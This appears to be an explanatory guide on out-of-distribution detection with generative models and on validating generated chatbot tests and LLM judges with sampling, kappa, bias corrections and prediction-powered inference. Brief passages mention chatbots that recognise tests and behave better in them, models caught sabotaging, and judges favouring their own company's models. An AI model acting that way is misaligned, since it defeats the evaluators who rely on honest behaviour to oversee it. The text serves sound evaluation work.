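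Large text-to-image models used without task-specific training can be more prone to shortcuts than discriminative models. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that matches images to captions and uses the same text encoder. When the backgrounds were given a conflicting texture, accuracy fell from 91% to 72% for Stable Diffusion and from 98% to 90% for OpenCLIP. Diffusion classification adds up the error over the whole image, so a large background can outweigh a small object. Stable Diffusion was better at matching properties to objects. For instance, it was less likely to call a strawberry yellow because a banana lay next to it. *BiGain* (2026) reports that FLUX.1-dev, a newer image generator, did barely better than guessing when used as a classifier in this way.

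Li, Kumar and Pathak say that diffusion classifiers require an impractical amount of computation. It may be acceptable when there are few classes and results aren't urgent. With two classes and 100 noise samples, for example, each image takes 200 runs of the model. Using 200 runs instead of one is hard to justify for a filter on live traffic, especially while the gain varies so much between collections.

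### Likelihood as an alarm

A classifier that could detect unfamiliar inputs could decline to classify them. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that identifies bacteria from their DNA. By some estimates, 60% to 80% of sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has yet described, and an ordinary classifier may confidently assign them to known ones. One method, proposed in 1994, is to fit a generative model to the training inputs and reject any input whose likelihood under the model is below a threshold. This requires no labels and no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

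Detecting anomalies by likelihood does not work reliably for images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the generator Glow on one collection of images and then gave it another. Glow can compute an image's exact likelihood, which they measured in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of colour values in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

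| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the unfamiliar images got the higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value makes a typical house number about 2^3,300 times as likely under the model as a typical animal or vehicle. A filter that rejects images below a likelihood threshold would therefore reject the animals and vehicles first. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same failure in two other kinds of generative model, including a variational autoencoder, and averaging five Glow models did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

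### Why unfamiliar images score high

House numbers have about the same average colours as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less around them. Suppose a model expects every colour value to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the unfamiliar images have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5. The average log-likelihood per value is then higher for the unfamiliar images by

(1² − 0.5²) / 2 = 0.375,

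which adds up to 1,152 over 3,072 values. In line with this, Nalisnick and colleagues could raise the likelihood of pictures by making them greyer, and pictures in a single flat colour scored highest of all, at 0.589 bits. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blame simplicity more generally. In a simple picture, each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, whatever the picture shows.

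High likelihood also does not make an input typical. If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 1,000 times, the most likely single sequence is all heads, which is about 10^70 times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But so many sequences have around 600 heads that the result is almost always one of them. The same thing can happen with images, which have thousands of dimensions. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a high likelihood but never generates one.

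Researchers disagree about how much this explains. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that the failures do not prove the models are wrong about their training data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) instead attributes the failures to poorly fitted models. For example, if the data form separate clusters and the model is a single bell curve, the likelihood peaks in the empty space between the clusters. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) also cites work that attributes the failures to estimation error rather than typicality.

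### Testing the repairs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed an alarm for likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For a batch of M inputs, it goes off if

| −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H | > ε,

where H is the average of −log p over the training data, and held-out data determine the limit ε. House numbers at 2.4 bits are far from the 3.4 bits of the training images, so the alarm can catch them. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult pairs, but results for the same pair differed drastically between generators. It also misses unfamiliar inputs whose likelihood happens to be ordinary. House numbers with enough added noise could reach 3.4 bits and pass. And it works best on large batches, whereas a filter usually has to judge one input at a time.

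Ren and colleagues subtract what any input of the general type would score. They train a second, background model on copies of the data with some of the content randomly changed, and calculate

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x).

In their DNA data, likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether a bacterium is new. Both models pick up this share, so its effect largely cancels out in the ratio. Using the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, but it still ranks the familiar sequence as the stranger one in about one in four pairs of a familiar and a new sequence. Serrà and colleagues correct for simplicity in a similar way, but replace the background model with an estimate of each image's complexity, such as its compressed file size.

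A likelihood ratio can be fragile too. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested whether models trained on CIFAR-10 could detect images of house numbers at varying brightness. With a background model trained on blurred images, the AUROC was 0.947 at normal brightness but fell to 0.312, worse than guessing, at 1.8 times normal brightness. Testing only the original images would have missed this failure.

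### What detectors use instead

Diffusion models also have this problem. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects their likelihoods. Other diffusion-based detectors at the time used reconstruction error instead, as the validators for generated test images do. The problem may matter less outside images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that it is rare in tabular data.

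Many detectors use the classifier itself. They raise an alarm when its highest class probability is low, when several separately trained classifiers give an uncertain average, or when the input lies far from every class in the network's activations. The last method often uses the Mahalanobis distance,

min over k of (f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k),

where f(x) stands for the activations, μ_k for their average in class k, and Σ for their covariance, which describes how they vary together. This amounts to fitting a bell curve to each class, as in the bird example, but to activations instead of raw inputs.

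Even here, a model that fits the familiar data better can be worse at detecting anomalies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes an experiment that gradually replaced Σ in such a model of ImageNet with a matrix that ignores how the activations vary. As the model's fit to ImageNet worsened, its detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved. Training improves the fit to familiar inputs, but detection also depends on where unfamiliar inputs fall, and the training data contain no information about that.

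The newest proposals still use generative models but look at more than the total likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* maps an input back to the random noise the generator would have made it from, and tests whether the result looks like genuine noise. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes most earlier fixes for reducing an input to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the likelihoods from every part of a layered model, but it tests batches rather than single inputs.

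## How to validate generated tests and model judgements

Suppose a team generates 10,000 test prompts for a chatbot, and a judge model flags 8% of the answers as harmful. That figure can be misleading because some prompts may be invalid or no longer match their labels, the prompts may miss important failures, or the judge's verdicts may be wrong. Each problem needs its own check, since valid prompts can still cover too little, and the judge can misread answers even when the prompts are good.

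### Reviewing a random sample

To check validity, people review a random sample of the prompts. It has to be random because the examples that a team picks out for itself tend to be the striking ones. If reviewers accept 80 of 100 sampled prompts, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.8 · 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.078,

so between about 72% and 88% of all the prompts are valid. A sample of 400 would halve the margin. The team should also sample the apparent failures separately because, as with DILLEMA's pictures, these may be valid less often than the rest.

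At least two people should rate each item independently, using a written definition and without first seeing the model's verdict. Seeing the verdict pulls human labels towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this flaw in its own check of a judge, where the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict.

Raw agreement between raters can look impressive when nearly every item gets the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

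κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

A is the share of items on which two raters agree. C is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two raters each accept 90 of 100 prompts. Both accept 84 and both reject 4, so they agree on 88%. By chance they would agree on 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

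In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people labelled 90 chatbot responses and agreed 88.9% of the time, almost the same as in the example. But kappa was higher, at 0.76, because the labels were more evenly balanced and chance agreement was only about 54%. A model judge agreed with the same people 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, so it looks about as consistent with people as they are with each other. With only 90 responses, though, each percentage has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so the judge could be noticeably worse than a person.

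A low kappa often means that the definition is unclear, and reading the items the raters disagreed on usually shows where. Two raters can also misunderstand a definition in the same way, so a high kappa does not prove that the labels are right.

### Finding out what the tests miss

Reviewing the prompts in a test set cannot reveal which ones are missing. A team can look for these gaps by deliberately breaking copies of the system and checking whether the tests detect the faults. One copy of the home-repair chatbot's filter might ignore requests about garages, and another might let through anything written in Spanish.

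Suppose the tests expose 8 of 10 planted faults, and the same tests found 12 real faults in the original system. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the system has about 12 / 0.8 = 15 real faults, so about three are still undiscovered. This estimate is rough because, with only ten planted faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, which puts the total between 12 and 27. Assuming that real faults are as easy to find is also optimistic, since a team can plant only the faults it has thought of. The audit that caught openly sabotaging models had a similar limitation, because those models were not trained to hide.

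To test privacy, Zhou recommends planting invented names and record numbers in the documents that an assistant searches, then trying to make the assistant reveal them. An invented number that appears where it should not is a definite failure, so this test needs no judge.

Failures in real use are a second check on coverage. The team collects confirmed failures that were found after it finished the tests, and counts how many the tests would have caught. If the tests would have caught 10 of 40, the other 30 show where to extend the set. Once the team has added those 30, it needs newer failures to repeat the check. User complaints also miss some failures, because users are more likely to report a refusal than a wrong answer they believed. A random sample of real conversations includes some of the failures that users don't report.

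### What a clean result proves

The 3/n limit on the failure rate after n clean tests comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is r, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 300 tests produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% there would be no failures in 300 tests only about one time in 20.

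The bound holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. Suppose a generator never writes a certain kind of question, which makes up 5% of real use. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate on the other 95% is below 0.1%, but the overall rate could still be about 5%. Near-copies also weaken the result. If the 3,000 tests are 30 questions reworded 100 times each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, for which the bound is about 10%. The bound also doesn't apply to real use if the chatbot recognises the tests and behaves better in them.

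Finally, the bound of 3/n assumes that the judge notices every failure. If a judge has sensitivity s and flags nothing in n tests, the bound rises to 3/(s · n). *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling real transactions and found only about a fifth of the defect patterns that people found. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, but people confirmed 23 defects. At a sensitivity of one fifth, 3,000 tests without a flag would give a bound of 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

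### Correcting the judge's count

When a judge does flag answers, its false alarms distort the count as well. With sensitivity s, specificity p and base rate b, the share of answers that it flags is

q = s · b + (1 − p) · (1 − b).

Rogan and Gladen solved this for b in 1978, for use with screening tests:

b = (q + p − 1) / (s + p − 1).

If a judge flags 8% of answers with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate of harmful answers is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 3.75%. At that rate, 375 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the judge flags about 319 of them. It also flags about 481 of the 9,625 harmless answers. The correction gives the right total of harmful answers but doesn't show which flags are wrong.

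When harm is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. It would be 2.5% with a specificity of 0.94 and zero with 0.92. A team that measures specificity on 100 harmless answers has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so it cannot tell these two cases apart. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, specificity on one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The formula also cannot correct the rate for the batch with 23 confirmed defects and no flags, because it never gives more than zero when q = 0.

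*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, then corrected the share it flagged for the model's error rates. The model's specificity was 0.968, so a flagged share below 3.2% gave a negative estimate, which the study set to zero. Such a zero means that the judge is too inaccurate to measure the rate, not that no pairs were similar. The study measured sensitivity on 70 pairs and specificity on 94, then applied both to 65,704 pairs, assuming that the error rates were the same throughout.

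A judge that flags at random has s + p = 1, so the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as s + p approaches 1.

### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) measures the judge's net error directly instead of estimating its sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge has graded 10,000 answers and flagged 8%. People then label another 400 answers drawn at random from the same source, and the judge grades these too.

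| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Harmless | 19 | 366 | 385 |
| All answers | 32 | 368 | 400 |

The human labels alone give a rate of 15/400, or 3.75%, with a margin of 1.96 · √(0.0375 · 0.9625 / 400), or 1.9 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference adds the judge's verdicts:

1. On the 10,000 answers, the judge's rate is 8%.
2. On the 400 labelled answers, the judge flagged 19 too many and missed 2, a net excess of 17, or 4.25%.
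3. Subtracting the excess gives 8% − 4.25% = 3.75%.

To find the margin, count each false flag as +1, each miss as −1 and each correct verdict as 0. The variance of these errors is 21/400 − 0.0425² = 0.0507, and the variance of the flags is 0.08 · 0.92 = 0.0736. The margin is

1.96 · √(0.0507 / 400 + 0.0736 / 10,000) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. Adding 10,000 verdicts has made the estimate less precise than the 400 human labels were alone. The judge made 21 errors on a sample with only 15 harmful answers, so correcting for its errors adds more noise than its verdicts remove.

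Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge a weight w:

estimate = human rate + w · (judge's rate on the 10,000 − judge's rate on the 400).

At w = 0 the judge has no influence, and w = 1 gives the untuned method. The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts f follow the human labels Y:

w = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + 400/10,000) · Var(f)).

The covariance is 13/400 − 0.0375 · 0.08 = 0.0295, so w is 0.0295 / (1.04 · 0.0736), or about 0.39. The judge flagged 8% of both sets, so the estimate stays at 3.75%. The variance of Y − w · f is 0.0243, and the margin falls to

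1.96 · √(0.0243 / 400 + 0.39² · 0.0736 / 10,000) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 points. People would need to label about 584 answers to get the same margin without a judge, so the 10,000 verdicts are worth about 184 human labels. A million more verdicts would hardly change this.

The correlation between verdicts and labels limits how much the judge can help. With the best weight and unlimited verdicts, the judge removes a share of the variance equal to the square of that correlation, which is 33% here. The same judge would remove 67% if half of all answers were harmful, but only about 1% if one in 1,000 were. A mediocre judge therefore adds little when harm is rare, because false flags far outnumber true ones. Making the judge more specific, so that it raises fewer false flags, helps much more than running it on more answers. With 4 false flags in the sample instead of 19, the margin would be 1.1 points.

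Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples even the untuned method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that for yes/no labels the tuned method matches the most efficient estimator possible. But Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the Rogan-Gladen correction has the advantage of staying accurate when the base rate changes between the labelled sample and the test, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

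The last column of the table shows this for the example. The true rate has doubled to 7.5%, the judge now flags 11.1% of answers, and the team reuses its 400 old labels.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in points | Estimate after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.75% | 1.9 | 3.75% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.75% | 2.7 | 7.5% |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 3.75% | 2.3 | 6.8% |
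| Prediction-powered, tuned | 3.75% | 1.5 | 4.9% |

The tuned method gives so much weight to the human rate that it is the best choice when the labels are fresh but a poor one when they are old.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when a judge with the Rogan-Gladen correction beats a purely human estimate that uses the same labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and verdicts cost nothing, both must exceed about 85% when half the answers are positive. By the same formula, they must exceed about 97% when 3.75% of the answers are positive. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots, was good enough, but the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier collection.

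### When a model may replace a human rater

Some developers want to stop paying for routine labels altogether. Kappa alone cannot justify that, because no particular value marks the point at which a model is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with individual people instead. Their test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items:

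1. Set one rater aside. For each item, compare both the model's answer and this rater's answer with those of the remaining raters.
2. Calculate how often the model matches the others at least as well as the rater does, and how often the reverse is true. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance ε, which reflects the higher cost of human labels.
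4. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the model does at least as well as the first rater on 88 of 100 items, and the rater does at least as well as the model on 84. With ε = 0.1, the model's 0.88 is well above the 0.74 it has to beat (0.84 − 0.1). On nine of the study's ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompt.

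Omar, Dror and colleagues (*AltRA-Test*, 2026) object that this requires the same people to label every item, which was not the case in 11 of the 20 datasets they collected. Their version repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. It measures agreement before and after the swap with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters. The swap may increase disagreement by at most 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed labels must stay reliably above 0.56.

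With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. This rose to 95 when each model used its best prompt, although choosing the prompt on the same data inflates that figure. Results varied widely by task, with every model passing for a set of restaurant reviews and none passing for hate speech with the standard prompt. About 100 items were often enough to reach a decision.

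One dataset, made up of photographs, had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Passing the test shows only how a model compares with the people it was tested against. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so the researchers advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. A model can also pass by following the majority while misjudging what a smaller group finds harmful. Where that matters, developers can run the test separately for each group. The test cannot detect errors that people and the model share. Even after a model passes, developers still need to correct its count of harmful answers, because a model that judges as well as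 a typical rater still makes mistakes. When harm is rare, a few false alarms per hundred answers are enough to distort the total.

### When people disagree with each other

The corrections above assume that each answer has one right label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this is often false, because instructions can be ambiguous and reasonable people can differ. They distinguish real differences in interpretation from lapses of attention, and from the effect of rating forms that usually make raters pick one answer even when they consider two reasonable.

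Under a vague policy, a rater might find both "harmful" and "harmless" defensible for the person who has lost the key to a sister's house. If people in doubt tend to choose "harmless" and the judge tends to choose "harmful", the results show a disagreement even though both would rate the same two answers as reasonable. Another judge may score well only because it settles doubtful cases the way people do.

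Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. They had five commercial models judge whether online comments were toxic. The model they selected using the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for more than one reasonable answer. Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge towards the human labels, so any distortion of those labels by the rating form remains in the corrected results.

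Someone must also decide what share of raters has to call an answer harmful for it to count as harmful. If 4 of 10 raters do, the answer counts as harmful under a 30% threshold but not under a 50% one. Changing the threshold can therefore change a chatbot's measured failure rate even when the chatbot stays the same. Keeping every individual label, not just the majority verdict, lets a team recalculate the rate under another threshold.

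### Checking again after a change

A judge's error rates apply to one version of the judge, one prompt and one kind of material. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Each replacement went wrong differently:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. If only the average has moved, a team can recalibrate the scale.
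- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No recalibration can repair a changed order, so a team has to rescore its old material or keep the old judge.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. A team should not use such a judge at all.

Comparing averages would have shown only that Mistral had become more lenient. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before a new judge takes over. It looks first for collapsed scores, then for a changed ranking, and then for a shifted average. They set the thresholds by convention after seeing some of the data, so the thresholds are a starting point. The check must also use material from the intended task because a judge's performance can vary by task. The same Mistral model could still distinguish good code from bad.

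A judge model accessed through a commercial service can change without notice. If the share of flagged answers rises, either the chatbot has got worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two with anchors, a fixed set of human-labelled items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Changes in the chatbot cannot affect the anchors' scores, so if those scores move, the judge has changed.

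Looking for such a change after every new score creates a problem of its own. An ordinary significance test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and repeating it gives it many chances. In Li's experiments, it raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method instead works like a series of bets against the judge's stability. It starts with a stake of 1 and, after each rescored anchor, multiplies the stake by

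1 + λ · (g₀ − g).

Here g is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to between 0 and 1, g₀ is its original average, and λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the result is known. If the judge has not changed, this factor averages 1, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks. A second series of bets, with the sign reversed, detects changes in the other direction, and the alarm threshold is higher to allow for both. The method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs with a silent version change, and in 110 of 120 runs in which a stricter prompt had also set off the alarm for the chatbot.

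*PromptOps* (2026) notes that a judge can lose agreement with people because users ask new kinds of questions or the policy changes, even if the judge stays the same. Fixed anchors would not reveal this, so the team also needs fresh labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service in which people review about 300 items a week, with extra weight on new ones. If the judge drifts, the team retunes it, reviews the new rubric by hand and keeps the old one in case it has to revert. During a large trial, the judge never drifted far enough to need retuning. The reviewers also look for problems that agreement figures don't capture, and rewrite the guidelines when one recurs.

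A new version of the chatbot is another reason to recheck the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that the Rogan-Gladen correction can use one set of labels for several chatbots only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them. Judges that favour their own company's models don't meet this condition.

### Results in a safety argument

Developers of medical, financial and other regulated software must justify a release to people outside the team. They often do this with a safety argument, which starts from the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, splits that claim into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence. Zhou cites AMLAS, a framework for building such arguments for machine learning components. Zhou also discusses guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization, and notes that such documents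 set out what developers must demonstrate but not how to test a language model.

Zhou's example is an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software. One hazard is that it gives medical advice, which is outside its purpose. Suppose the developer claims that this happens in fewer than 5% of answers to questions that invite such advice, and the evidence is the estimate of 3.75% with a margin of 1.5 points. The upper limit is about 5.3%, so the evidence does not support the claim, even though the estimate is below 5%. The developer needs more labels, a better judge or a better assistant. The developer should also state where the questions came from, how well the raters agreed, which planted faults the tests found, and which version of the judge graded the answers, so that an auditor can challenge each assumption separately.

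Zhou recommends deciding in advance which results will block a release, and having people other than the developers review the tests. For high-risk uses, the assistant can first run alongside the existing process, with its answers recorded but not acted on. The developer should keep a fixed regression suite of important cases and past failures, and rerun it whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search method or the documents change. The developer should also add successful red-team attacks to the suite, and include the records of each attack and its repair in the safety argument.

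A regression suite shows whether old faults have returned, but it cannot measure the failure rate because its tests were chosen for past failures. Each estimate like the 3.75% needs a new random sample, labelled by people who have not seen the judge's verdicts.
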